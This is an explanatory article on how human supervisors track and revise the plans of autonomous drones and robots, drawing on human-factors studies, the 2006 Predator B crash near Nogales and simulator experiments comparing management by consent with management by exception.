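# How human supervisors follow and change the plans of autonomous robots

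## What a supervisor needs to know about a robot's plan

An autonomous robot can work for minutes or hours without anyone steering it. A person gives it a goal, and software plans the steps, carries them out and revises them if conditions change. Unmanned aircraft, planetary rovers and driverless taxis all work this way to some degree. A human supervisor usually stays responsible for the outcome. The supervisor sets goals, watches the robots work and steps in when necessary, often from far away and often supervising several at once.

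Engineers call the arrangement supervisory control. In the workshop report *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) compare it to an office in which a manager gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions, then report back in summary. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. In the strict sense of the term, the computer also reads the sensors and adjusts the machine by itself, with only a blanket authorisation from the supervisor.

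A simple example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to stop the automatic doors from closing. The operator has to know what the doors are about to do, notice the passenger and act before the doors shut. On a larger scale, a supervisor of robots must likewise track the plan, recognise events that upset it and revise it in time.

### Goal, plan, current action and route

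A goal is the result the supervisor wants, such as pictures of a certain building within 11 minutes. A plan is the set of actions, routes, timings and assignments that a robot or group of robots is meant to follow to reach the goal. The planner is the software that produces plans. Several plans may serve one goal, and the planner, the supervisor or both may choose among them. This choice is called plan selection.

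The current action is what the robot is doing now, such as climbing, searching, or following a car. The route is its path over the ground. A map with a moving symbol shows the route and very little else. A drone flying north along a road might be on its way to a building, searching the road for a missing person, or going home with a weak battery. All three produce the same line on the map, but the supervisor would need to respond differently to each if the drone slowed down.

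*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) describes DroneResponse, a search system in which each drone has an internal state, such as "searching" or "tracking", and rules for switching between states. When the camera software detects a person with enough confidence, the drone leaves its search pattern and follows that person. In one simulated mission, the software mistook a ball for a person, and the drone began to track the ball. A map would show only that the drone had changed course. To see the mistake, the supervisor needs to know that the drone has switched from searching to tracking, and needs the picture that caused the switch. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang therefore break an explanation into an event (such as mist), the drone's action (flying lower and slower) and the reason for it (to see better).

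Supervisors also benefit from distinguishing the goal from the plan, because a plan can fail while the goal is still achievable. Sheridan and Hennessy describe control as a stack of levels, in which the reason for a decision lies one level up and the resources for carrying it out lie one level down. For example, a supervisor who knows only a drone's planned route can correct its flying, but may not think of sending a different drone without also knowing that the route is meant to get pictures by a deadline.

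### A drone that will arrive too late

In a hypothetical case, a supervisor has two drones in the air. The first is 12 km from a building and flying at 20 metres per second, so it should arrive in 10 minutes. Its pictures are due in 11 minutes, which leaves one minute to spare. The second drone is on patrol elsewhere.

The first drone flies as planned for four minutes and covers 4.8 km. Then it meets a headwind of 5 metres per second, which cuts its ground speed to 15 metres per second. The last 7.2 km will now take 8 minutes instead of 6, so the drone will arrive at minute 12.

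The second drone is 9 km away on the other side of the building, so the same wind blows from behind it and raises its ground speed to 25 metres per second. It can reach the building in 6 minutes, but it must abandon its patrol.

| Option | Distance left | Ground speed | Flying time | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First drone, original plan | 12 km at minute 0 | 20 m/s | 10 min | minute 10 |
| First drone, headwind from minute 4 | 7.2 km at minute 4 | 15 m/s | 8 min | minute 12 |
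| Second drone, sent at minute 4 | 9 km | 25 m/s | 6 min | minute 10 |
| Second drone, sent at minute 5 | 9 km | 25 m/s | 6 min | minute 11 |

If the second drone leaves after minute 5, it will also be late, so the supervisor has 60 seconds to notice the problem, decide what to do and reassign the drone.

### What each task requires

*Tracking the plan* means knowing which plan is running, what should be happening now and what should happen next. In the example, the supervisor needs to know the deadline, the planned arrival time, the first drone's planned position at each moment and the second drone's current assignment. The first drone's position alone is nearly useless here, because at minute 4 the drone is on the right route and exactly at its planned position, but the plan has already failed. Designers call an interface transparent to the extent that it shows what the automation is doing,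 why, and what outcome it predicts, and some experiments grade transparency in levels.

*Recognising a disrupting event* means spotting a change in the robot, its surroundings or its orders that makes the current plan fail or become a poor choice. The headwind is such an event. It shows up as a plan deviation, a measurable gap between what the plan predicted and what is happening or is now expected to happen.

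The choice of gap can determine whether the supervisor learns of a delay in time to act. After one minute of headwind the drone has flown 900 metres instead of 1,200, so it is 300 metres short but only 15 seconds behind schedule. An alarm set for 30 seconds behind schedule would sound at minute 6, one minute after the last chance to send the second drone. But the expected arrival time jumps from minute 10 to minute 12 as soon as the software recalculates it with the new ground speed, so displaying it gives the supervisor the whole 60 seconds to decide whether to send the second drone.

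Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 specialists in unmanned vehicles for *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* and found that operators tried to look ahead but mostly reacted to alerts after a problem had surfaced. Some wrote starting values on their screens with dry-erase markers so that they could see how far the live readings had deviated from them.

An alert also does not show what caused it. Cook and Smallman describe the MQ-9 Reaper, a large military drone whose pilots receive an alert when the aircraft is not close to its assigned altitude. In one mode, the aircraft prioritizes speed over altitude for a while, then corrects its altitude. The same alert appears when the speed lever in the control station is not fully forward, in which case the aircraft will not correct itself. Pilots have to consult other displays to find out which cause applies. In *Automation*,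 Sheridan lists diagnosis as a separate function of the supervisor, between monitoring and intervening, and the Reaper alert is a good argument for separating it.

The supervisor in the two-drone case has little time to diagnose the problem. If the headwind is a gust that dies before minute 8, the first drone will still meet the deadline without help, but the supervisor cannot wait until minute 8 to find out. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) describes this as the trade-off that most theories of supervisory control acknowledge. More evidence improves the supervisor's judgement, but waiting for it can make intervention harder or impossible. A wind forecast for the next ten minutes would help this supervisor more than a more detailed map.

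*Revising the plan*, or replanning, means changing or replacing it during the mission. For this the supervisor needs to know the alternatives, their likely results, what each would sacrifice and the latest time each can be chosen. Sending the second drone means giving up a patrol, so the supervisor has to know what the patrol is for. Alternatively, the first drone could arrive on time by raising its airspeed from 20 to a little over 22 metres per second, if its engine and battery allow it. After reassigning the second drone, the supervisor returns to plan tracking, checking that the drone has accepted the new assignment and turned towards the building.

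Sheridan and Hennessy describe what an ideal system would do for a person in this position. It would give all the information the decision requires and no more, in the most understandable form. It would also draw attention to conditions such as failures, and suggest courses of action or at least lay out their likely results. In the example, this would take perhaps two lines on a screen: the first drone will be a minute late, and the second can be on time if it leaves within 60 seconds and gives up its patrol.

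How much of this work should go to software depends partly on what people expect software to do well. Cook and Smallman asked 13 of their specialists to divide the tasks between people and automation as they would want it about 20 years ahead. The specialists gave much of the detecting and assessing to automation and wanted more human involvement in deciding on a course of action. These are the expectations of experienced operators, but nobody had tested the division with working equipment.

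### Situation awareness and workload

Researchers describe how well a supervisor is keeping up in terms of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to follow. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* credits the formal definition to a 1995 paper by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, who divided the concept into perception, comprehension and projection.

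The two-drone case shows how these parts differ. A supervisor who reads "15 m/s" on the display has perceived the change. Comprehension means realising that wind, rather than a failing motor, has slowed the drone, and that the spare minute has gone. Projection means working out that arrival will be at minute 12 and that the second drone must leave by minute 5. A supervisor who only perceives the change can still lose the mission. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang argue that supervisors of autonomous drones also need to comprehend the drones' reasons for acting, since they cannot otherwise judge whether an action is correct.

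Workload is the burden that a task places on the person doing it. The usual measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire developed by Sandra Hart and colleagues at NASA in the 1980s. According to NASA, people rate their experience on six scales, and the overall score is a weighted average of the ratings. HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) explains that three scales cover the task's mental, physical and temporal demands (temporal demand is time pressure), while the other three cover the person's effort, frustration and performance.

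The weights can change the score. Suppose the supervisor of the two drones rates time pressure at 90 out of 100 and the other five scales at 30. A plain average gives 40. If time pressure carries a third of the total weight and the other scales share the rest, the score is 50. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) compared versions of the questionnaire with and without the weighting step and argued for keeping it because it yields more insight with a reasonable burden on participants. Scores from studies that handle the weights differently are not directly comparable.

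A low NASA-TLX score also needs careful interpretation, because the scale measures how hard the work felt. A supervisor who never noticed the headwind could honestly report an easy ten minutes, so workload scores are most useful alongside a measure of what the person detected and did.

### Automation bias

Accepting a planner's solution is tempting under time pressure. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang define automation bias as the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without question and ignore available evidence against it.

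Suppose the planner recommends the second drone because an old wind reading showed a tailwind, but a current reading on the same screen shows calm air along that drone's route. In calm air the drone flies at 20 metres per second and needs seven and a half minutes to cover its 9 km. Even if it leaves at minute 4, it arrives half a minute late. A supervisor who approves the recommendation without checking the wind gives up the patrol and still misses the deadline.

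Supervisors may not have time to check everything in a plan. A supervisor who has 60 seconds to decide and recalculates every flying time may reach the right answer too late to use it. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that operators who do not trust a system may spend much extra time checking its low-level functions, even when the system deserves their trust. This behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems to the operator. The display can help by showing the one or two assumptions on which a recommendation depends next to the recommendation.

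### Management by consent and management by exception

Finally, a supervisor must know what will happen if he or she does nothing. Under management by consent, the automation proposes a plan and waits for approval. Under management by exception, it carries out its plan unless the supervisor objects in time. These are adjacent steps on Sheridan's ten-step scale, reproduced by Dekker and Woods, which runs from no assistance to a machine that ignores the supervisor.

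In the two-drone case, a planner working by consent displays "send second drone?" at minute 4 and waits. If the supervisor is busy until minute 5, the patrol continues and nobody gets the pictures on time. A planner working by exception announces that it will send the second drone in 30 seconds. If the supervisor is busy, the drone leaves at four and a half minutes and arrives in time, provided the wind holds. But if the patrol was guarding something more important than the pictures, the drone has abandoned the more important task because the supervisor didn't object. Which arrangement is safer depends on which of these losses is worse and on how often the planner is right. Experimenters have compared the two arrangements in a simulation with four aircraft.

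Dekker and Woods give reasons to doubt that management by exception is the lighter job, even though the supervisor need only deal with what goes wrong. They define an anomaly as behaviour of the process that departs from expectation, and an exception as a judgement that whoever is in charge of the process is not handling it well. The headwind is an anomaly, but the supervisor has nothing to correct if the planner has already found the second drone and is about to send it. To know that, the supervisor has to see the planner's response as well as the wind.

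Dekker and Woods took practising air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers through invented incidents in a future system in which aircraft would largely choose their own routes. The controllers found it hard to justify intervening early, because they had little evidence for taking back authority that others held, but if they waited, they had to take over in the middle of a deteriorating situation. Computer alerts did not solve this problem, because alerts with a fixed threshold tended to come either too early or too late. The study concerned crewed aircraft and a system that did not yet exist, so it does not show how often a supervisor of drones would face the same dilemma. However, Dekker and Woods also cite a 1976 report of a similar problem in working plants. Supervisors at newly automated steelworks could see little of what the automatic control was doing. Unsure whether their own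 actions would interfere with a correction already under way, they often let the problem grow.

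## The 2006 Predator B crash near Nogales and the lost-link plan

In April 2006 the crew of an unmanned aircraft in Arizona went further than the steelworks supervisors and handed their problem to the automation, which had no way to solve it. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) used the aircraft, a Predator B with a 66-foot wingspan, to watch the southern border. The military version is the MQ-9 Reaper. At about 03:50 on 25 April the aircraft hit a desert hillside 10 nautical miles north-west of Nogales airport, within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

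The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, investigated the crash, its first involving an unmanned aircraft, and issued 22 safety recommendations (NTSB, 2007). Investigators could use recorded telemetry to trace the aircraft's behaviour to the second. Nobody had recorded the conversation inside the control station, so they had to rely on interviews after the crash for evidence of what the crew believed.

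### Two consoles and one lever

The crew worked in a ground control station at Libby Army Airfield in Sierra Vista. According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), the station had two nearly identical consoles, PPO-1 and PPO-2. A pilot employed by the manufacturer, General Atomics, normally flew the aircraft from PPO-1, and a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from PPO-2. Each console had a "condition lever" whose function depended on which console was being used to fly the aircraft.

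| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the camera console |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve, so the engine can run | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Shuts the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Aft | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

The lever on the camera console was usually in the middle position, so a pilot who transferred control to that console without first pushing the lever forward would stop the engine. To prevent this, the checklist required the pilot to match the levers on the two consoles before the transfer, with a pilot in each seat. CBP's own procedure called for the avionics technician to act as co-pilot.

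The consoles often froze, so crews had reason to know the checklist well. A log in the station listed 16 lockups since 12 December 2005. Two of them came just before the accident flight and delayed its take-off until the technician swapped the two consoles' main processor cards. In its *Safety Recommendation* letter to CBP (2007), the NTSB objected that such a swap may only move an unsolved problem to the backup console.

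### From the frozen screen to the crash

The accident pilot began his second turn at the controls at 03:00. Soon after, the lower screen on PPO-1 went blank and came back with frozen data. The pilot asked the camera operator to give up the seat at PPO-2, and at some point he telephoned his instructor, who was in a building across the ramp. He then transferred control to PPO-2 without using the checklist. He told investigators that he checked the ignition and the stability system but was in a hurry and did not match the levers.

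The table combines the recorded times with the crew's accounts.

| Time | What the aircraft did | What the crew believed | What the crew could see and hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 03:32:57 | Flew normally, on autopilot | PPO-1 had locked up, so control had to move | Frozen data on PPO-1, and a notice of the lockup on PPO-2 |
| 03:32:57 to 03:33:01 | Lost its fuel supply and engine as control moved to PPO-2 | The pilot did not realise that the lever had cut off the fuel | An engine-out warning on PPO-2's lower display, and a tone common to all faults |
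| 03:33:15 to 03:34:11 | Lost height, pitched up and then down, and turned left | The pilot saw that it was not holding altitude but did not know why, and thought PPO-2 had locked up too | No camera picture, no engine data on the upper display, and a "speed priority" warning |
| 03:35:03 | Glided without power and began its lost-link plan | It would climb to 15,000 feet and fly a stored route | All telemetry and video stopped |
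| 03:40 | Went on gliding, without contact | The link was down; the pilot did not know where the aircraft was | No data from the aircraft |

The engine-out warning came 2 minutes and 2 seconds before the telemetry stopped. The NTSB found that the PPO-2 console had not locked up during that time and that a pilot who diagnosed the fault quickly should have been able to restart the engine. A Coast Guard crew had done so in July 2004, after a change of console shut down the engine of a very similar aircraft. At Nogales, the instructor came in just after the link was lost, looked at the console and pointed out that the controls were in the wrong position.

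The displays made this diagnosis harder. On PPO-1, the upper display normally showed engine data, which turned red when the engine had a problem. PPO-2 did not usually show these data because a camera operator does not need them. The lower display did show the engine-out warning, but among several other highlighted warnings that were not ordered by urgency. The technician heard the tone but thought it meant that the satellite link had failed. The link did fail during the emergency, but only because the aircraft was switching off equipment to save its battery after the engine stopped.

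The "speed priority" warning could also have misled a pilot who knew the speed-first mode that Cook and Smallman describe. Such a pilot might have waited for the aircraft to correct its altitude by itself. The NTSB does not report whether the pilot in the Nogales crash noticed the warning.

The crew then broke the link on purpose. The technician remembered telling the pilot that they needed to start the lost-link procedure, while the pilot described the decision as his own. The technician switched off the ground data terminal, which carried the radio link, and the crew lost their last means of restarting the engine. The aircraft could not reopen its fuel valve automatically, and the crew could no longer do it remotely because the backup satellite link had already lost power.

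### How the lost-link plan worked

A lost-link plan is the stored plan that an unmanned aircraft follows when its control link fails. The link may never be restored, so this may be the last plan the aircraft follows. Supervisors of a Mars rover also have to settle plans before a gap in contact, but they can expect contact to resume.

Before every mission, the Predator B's crew uploaded the lost-link plan, which included an initial heading and altitude. The station's computer held three such plans, only one of which could be active at a time, and the crew chose among them based on where the aircraft was working. A pilot could change any part of a plan during the flight, and on the accident flight one pilot had moved the first waypoint to the position of the second.

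The aircraft started the plan when it stopped receiving commands, whether the link had failed or the crew had switched it off. The NTSB gives the sequence for an aircraft with a working engine:

1. The aircraft turns to the stored heading, goes to full power and climbs for 51 seconds at 105 knots. It skips this step if it is already above the stored altitude, or less than 200 feet below it.
2. It creates a waypoint 2.5 nautical miles away along the stored heading, at the stored altitude, and flies there.
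3. Once it has reached both the waypoint and the altitude, or after 30 minutes, it follows a stored series of positions and altitudes that form a loop.
4. It keeps flying the loop until the crew restores the link. It cannot land by itself, so if the link stays down it eventually runs out of fuel and crashes somewhere along the route.

Because of the last step, the choice of route affects public safety. A contractor picked the waypoints using a satellite imagery website, where some of the images were one to three years old. CBP checked the waypoints on the same website, and neither used any other method to confirm that they avoided populated areas.

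### What people expected the aircraft to do

The crew switched off the ground terminal, relying on a procedure that called for a climb to 15,000 feet. But the altitude stored in the aircraft was 9,000 feet, which another pilot had entered while setting up the mission. That altitude suited the take-off area, but the NTSB found that somebody should have raised it when the aircraft left that area, and that the pilot did not understand what would happen if nobody did.

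If the link had failed with the engine running and the aircraft at its assigned 15,000 feet, the aircraft would have skipped the climb, because it was already above 9,000 feet, and descended toward a waypoint at 9,000 feet. That is 5,000 feet below the airspace the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had reserved for these flights, which extended from 14,000 to 16,000 feet. The FAA's permit also called for a turn northward at the last assigned altitude, but the stored heading was 260 degrees, slightly south of west.

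The air traffic controllers expected yet another route, which also differed from the stored plan. The aircraft had lost its link several times before, and both the controller and his manager expected it to repeat its earlier course, along a corridor north of Nogales at 15,000 feet and back to Libby. CBP had since revised some of its lost-link plans without sending the controllers the new versions. The permit also required the pilot to tell the controllers immediately which plan the aircraft was following, its last known position and its remaining fuel, but he and the controller never discussed the plan.

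These expectations mattered because there was little other information about the aircraft. Its transponder, which reports identity and altitude to radar stations, had shut down to save the battery. If the aircraft sank steadily from 15,000 feet to the crash site at about 3,800 feet, it lost roughly 660 feet a minute and left the reserved airspace about 90 seconds after the engine stopped. About five minutes later, at 03:39:45, the controller lost the transponder signal and only then closed the airspace from 15,000 feet to the ground. Controllers at Tucson did the same at 03:52, when the aircraft had probably already crashed. Neither the pilot nor the controllers declared an emergency.

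### Plan tracking, control layout and training

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist, which led to the fuel cut-off, and the absence of an instructor from the control station. It listed the repeated lockups, the manufacturer's poor maintenance procedures and CBP's weak supervision of the programme as contributing factors. It did not cite the lost-link plan as a cause or a contributing factor.

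The pilot's record supports this emphasis on training. He had 519 hours on the older Predator A, which has no condition lever, but only 27 on the Predator B. His training records show no practice in switching between consoles, and he had not completed five training events, including the two on handing over control. CBP had given him only verbal approval to fly, on the condition that an instructor was physically present.

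The layout matters at least as much as the pilot's haste, since the Coast Guard crew had already made the same mistake. The NTSB recommended changes to prevent accidental engine shutdowns, and distinct warnings ranked by urgency. Engineers had proposed blocking any transfer of control while the levers on the two consoles were in different positions, which would not depend on a hurried pilot remembering a checklist. The board could not judge the result because CBP and General Atomics had not released the design details.

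Plan tracking explains a smaller part of the accident. The pilot noticed that the aircraft was deviating from its plan by losing altitude, but he could not diagnose the cause. A display of the gap between planned and actual altitude would have shown him little he didn't already know. Correcting the stored altitude would not have saved the aircraft either, because it could not climb or hold altitude without an engine.

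The crew's more serious mistake about the lost-link plan was to treat it as a safe response to an unknown fault. The plan was designed for a working aircraft that had lost its link, but they used it on a disabled aircraft whose link still worked. If they had known that the plan depended on engine power, they might have looked for the cause of the descent first, although they would still have needed to suspect the engine. The NTSB found that pilots in the programme did not know what path the aircraft would actually fly first after losing its link. It recommended teaching them this path, discussing the plans face to face with controllers, and finding a way to restart the engine during a lost link.

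### The Fire Scout near Washington

On 2 August 2010 a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its link about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. FlightGlobal reported that it should have returned to base but flew north-west instead. It travelled 23 miles into restricted airspace, according to a Navy captain's statement in The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010). A Navy spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* said it was about 40 miles from the capital. IEEE Spectrum, citing a New York Times report, said the operators regained control by switching to another ground station, which took about 30 minutes.

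At Nogales, the aircraft began its stored plan, but people misunderstood what that plan was. The Fire Scout's operators apparently understood their aircraft's plan, but the aircraft did not follow it. The Navy blamed a software anomaly, and The Register also mentions a user action. Better training in the expected route would not have prevented that kind of failure, so operators also need a way to confirm what the aircraft is doing. A second ground station gave the Navy crew that chance. The Nogales crew also tried a second ground station, but their aircraft had already descended below the radio link's line of sight.

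These accounts of the Fire Scout are based on Navy statements to the press. They show that the lost-link behaviour failed, but they give much less evidence about the cause than the Nogales telemetry does.

### US proposals on lost links in 2025 and 2026

The main recent US proposal, the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025), usually called Part 108, concerns routine low-altitude drone flights beyond the operator's sight. It would not cover a flight like the one at Nogales, because its limit is 400 feet above the ground. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reported that the FAA had submitted the final version for White House review on 10 July 2026 without making its substance public. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the review was still going on in early December.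 The duties in the 2025 text are therefore still proposals.

Under that text, according to the law firm Pillsbury, operators would have to ensure reliable communications and have procedures for lost links. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* adds that they would have to assess hazards before flight. A procedure does not guarantee that the person on duty knows which heading and altitude are stored in the aircraft. CBP had a lost-link procedure in its permit, but the aircraft still took off with an altitude of 9,000 feet stored in its memory.

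For higher-risk operations, the FAA would also require an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety, and a flight coordinator, who would give high-level commands through automated systems instead of flying by hand. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported that some commenters on the proposal objected that this would remove human intervention as a safety backstop. The two Predator-type engine failures offer some support to each side. Direct control did not help the Nogales pilot, who could not tell what was wrong, but it let the Coast Guard crew restart their engine.

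## Who approves a new plan in a four-aircraft simulation

The Nogales crew accepted their aircraft's lost-link plan before take-off and could not change it after the link was lost. A supervisor of several aircraft may have to accept or reject changes throughout a mission, often with less than a minute for each. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) tested several ways of sharing these decisions, including management by exception. They used MAUVE, a simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which one person manages four highly autonomous aircraft.

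### Nineteen targets in half an hour

The simulated aircraft had to destroy air defence targets. They flew themselves and took off with a complete plan that listed each aircraft's targets, their order and their timing. Each session lasted 30 minutes and began with 19 targets. Every target had a 10-second window for arming the weapon, followed by a 20-second window for firing it. An aircraft that reached a live target circled there until it received another command, so a supervisor who forgot about it could miss every later target on its route.

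One screen showed a map of routes, targets and threat areas, on which participants could drag a route around a threat. They could also move a target from one aircraft to another. A second screen showed each aircraft's status, messages from commanders and the schedule. Participants had to revise the plan when a new target or threat appeared, when commanders cancelled a target, or when an aircraft failed and had to go home. The slow session had seven such events and the fast session 13, sometimes two or three in a minute.

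The schedule window came in four versions.

| Version (name in the study) | What the window showed | Who armed and fired |
|---|---|---|
| Table (manual) | Arrival times and deadlines as text | The supervisor |
| Timeline (passive) | The next 15 minutes as coloured bars | The supervisor |
| Workload forecast (active) | The timeline, with busy periods highlighted and delays recommended | The supervisor |
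| Automatic firing (super active) | The timeline, with up to 30 seconds' notice of each action | The automation, unless the supervisor vetoed it |

Automatic firing is management by exception. *Global vs. local decision support for multiple independent UAV schedule management* (Cummings and Brzezinski, 2010) classes the workload forecast as management by consent, because the software recommended schedule changes and the supervisor decided whether to pursue them. But supervisors faced different decisions in the two versions. Even with automatic firing, they had to reroute aircraft and reassign targets themselves. The experiment is therefore better evidence about dividing up the work than about two ways of approving the same plan.

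Twelve people took part, three for each version. Nine were air force officers or officer cadets, and nine had some experience as pilots. Each participant trained for at least 90 minutes, then completed one slow and one fast session.

### Results of slow and fast replanning

Mitchell and colleagues scored each session from 0 to 1,000, with points for destroying the right targets and checking the damage, and penalties for errors. Scores did not differ significantly between versions in the slow session. In the fast session, people with automatic firing scored significantly higher than people with the workload forecast, but not significantly higher than those with the table or the plain timeline.

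Automatic firing also produced the least waiting, defined as time when at least one aircraft needed the supervisor's attention to continue its mission. In all versions, most of this waiting occurred because the supervisor had not noticed that an aircraft needed help. These lapses accounted for 63% of waiting in the slow sessions and 72% in the fast ones, while queuing behind another aircraft accounted for only 5% and 11%. A quicker approval button would therefore have saved little time.

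Observers also rated situation awareness highest among people with automatic firing, who had more time to watch the map. But the ratings depended partly on missed targets and waiting time, so they are not independent evidence. The experimenters also tested situation awareness with typed questions during the sessions, but dropped the answers because they were inconsistent with the observers' ratings.

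Mitchell and colleagues' detailed results support a weaker claim than their summary, in which they warn that management by exception led to more strikes on friendly targets. The errors were strikes on targets that commanders had removed from the orders, and commanders announced each removal with a red message and a sound. Participants made eight such strikes, one in the slow sessions and seven in the fast ones. Automatic firing led to more of them than the timeline or the workload forecast, but people with the table, who gave every firing command themselves, made the most. With so few strikes, the differences between versions were far from significant (p = 0.878).

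Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the two groups made errors for different reasons. People with automatic firing became complacent and let the automation fire without watching it closely. People with the table coped with a heavy workload by scanning the screens in a fixed pattern, and may have fired as part of that routine.

The scoring also somewhat favoured automatic firing. A wrong strike lost 45 points, as much as an average target earned. A commander who saw hitting friendly forces as a disaster would set a much higher penalty, which could change the ranking.

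Supervisors with automatic firing correctly cancelled an action 13 times, but used the 30-second veto for only five of these. The other eight times, they removed the target from the aircraft's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these supervisors understood the problem well. Supervisors therefore relied more on correcting the plan than on the veto to prevent wrong strikes.

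### Why forecasts of busy periods disappointed

The workload forecast highlighted periods when several aircraft would be arming, firing or checking damage at once. It then recommended delaying a target to spread out the work. The supervisor had to request the delay from a simulated commander, who was more likely to agree if the request came early. The chance of approval was 1 − e^(−t/450), where t is the number of seconds before the deadline. This gives about 12% at one minute, 49% at five minutes and 86% at 15 minutes. Participants knew that early requests were more likely to be approved, but they did not know the formula.

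People with the forecast asked for more than twice as many delays as people with the table. They tried to remove clashes from the next 15 minutes for all four aircraft at once, although a delay that removed one clash could create another or make the aircraft late for later targets. Some kept asking for delays until the last moment, when approval was very unlikely. They also concentrated on the timeline and neglected the map, so they flew aircraft through threat areas or tried to fire when an aircraft was at the wrong target.

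A better forecast would have separated serious problems from minor ones. If two aircraft fired at the same time, the supervisor had a busy half-minute, but an aircraft that was running late would miss its target unless someone acted. The display drew attention to the simultaneous firings and did not show how uncertain its predictions were.

Cummings and Brzezinski tried to correct this with a display called StarVis. It showed both late arrivals and clashes, and participants could tick a target to see what new problems a delay would cause. One version showed the effects on a single aircraft, and another on all four. In a test with 15 students and young professionals, participants scored higher with the single-aircraft version than with either the all-aircraft version or a timeline without StarVis. Scores with the all-aircraft version were no better than with the timeline alone, and its users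 often ticked and unticked the same target to work out what had changed.

This scoring system penalised excessive delay requests, but the advantage remained after Cummings and Brzezinski adjusted for the number of requests. So predictions can help a supervisor under time pressure, but a prediction that covers every aircraft may take too long to read.

### Approving a plan without seeing its flaws

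Management by consent works only if the supervisor can recognise a bad proposal. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents, each with a different conflict, and responded to instructions from air traffic control, known as clearances. Some conflicts arose because the clearance set incompatible goals, and others because the aircraft's automation would carry out the clearance inappropriately.

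The pilots often missed these conflicts and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They had particular trouble noticing problems in how the automation would carry out a clearance, and were most likely to miss them when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the automation and to the pilots' difficulty predicting its behaviour.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes how some flight computers delete all the altitude restrictions for the descent when a pilot selects a different landing runway. Pilots tend to check that the automation has done what they expected, so they confirm the new runway and overlook the missing restrictions. An approval screen should therefore list every change in a new plan, including those the supervisor did not request. The list also has to be easy to read.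 In a simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect an error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar numbers.

Even a sound proposal may leave the supervisor knowing less about the plan. *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications* (Roth and Schulte, 2022) reports a study of ten military helicopter pilots in a simulator in Munich. Each pilot managed three unmanned aircraft and received requests from other units to borrow one. The pilot had to fit each request into the mission plan with no help, with several unranked solutions to choose from, or with a single solution that the planner rated best. The pilot had the final say in all three conditions.

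| Average result | No help | Unranked solutions | One proposed solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to deal with a request | 25.2 s | 17.9 s | 16.7 s |
| Workload, from 0 to 6 | 2.05 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| Error in recalling aircraft positions | 1.91 | 1.86 | 2.39 |

When given one proposed solution, pilots dealt with requests in a third less time than without help, but their error in recalling the aircraft's positions was 25% larger. Roth and Schulte suggest that working out a solution helps a pilot remember it, but they report that the results were not statistically significant. Some of the time saved may have come from the controls, because pilots working without help had to use buttons that were further apart.

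The pilots seemed to realise they had lost track of the aircraft. When asked to draw the area where each aircraft might be, they drew larger areas after working with a single proposal. A supervisor who knows their picture is out of date can at least check the map before approving the next change.

### Ten seconds to answer a rescue robot

*Management by exception* can work well when a mistake does little harm. In *Plan or not* (2014), 19 students each worked with a simulated robot in a damaged office building. They had 20 minutes to report casualties in as many rooms as possible while solving visual puzzles. After each action, the robot beeped and listed the actions it could take next. One version of the robot also highlighted the next action in its own plan, and carried it out if the student did not respond within 10 seconds. The other version had no plan and waited for the student to respond.

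Students with the planning robot reported more rooms and did better on the puzzles. At first they often chose the actions themselves. Over time they let the robot make more of the choices, then intervened more again near the end. Students with the waiting robot did no better than the planning robot did without human help.

The robot's plan was imperfect because only the students knew which doors were blocked. If a student failed to intervene, the robot might waste time pushing a blocked door, but it could then try another route. In MAUVE, an aircraft could destroy the wrong target if the supervisor failed to veto its plan.

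The students' questionnaire answers showed no significant loss of situation awareness with the planning robot. *Plan or not* reports a p-value of 0.67, but the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08, so the evidence that the students kept their situation awareness is weaker than the reported value suggests. The experiment did not include a robot that proposed the same actions and waited for approval. The results favour a robot with a plan over one without, but they do not show that 10 seconds is a good limit.

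### How long a supervisor needs to veto a plan

The beep marked the start of the students' 10 seconds. Without such a signal, a supervisor can miss a much longer window. For example, a supervisor might check five aircraft in turn, looking at each one's display for 10 seconds, so a full round takes 50 seconds. Each aircraft may propose a new plan at any moment. The plan appears only on that aircraft's display, without an alarm, and takes effect after 30 seconds.

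The supervisor returns to an aircraft 40 seconds after leaving it. A proposal that appears in the first 10 seconds of that absence takes effect before the supervisor gets back. The supervisor will see proposals that appear at any other time. These 10 seconds are a fifth of the 50-second round, so one proposal in five takes effect unseen.

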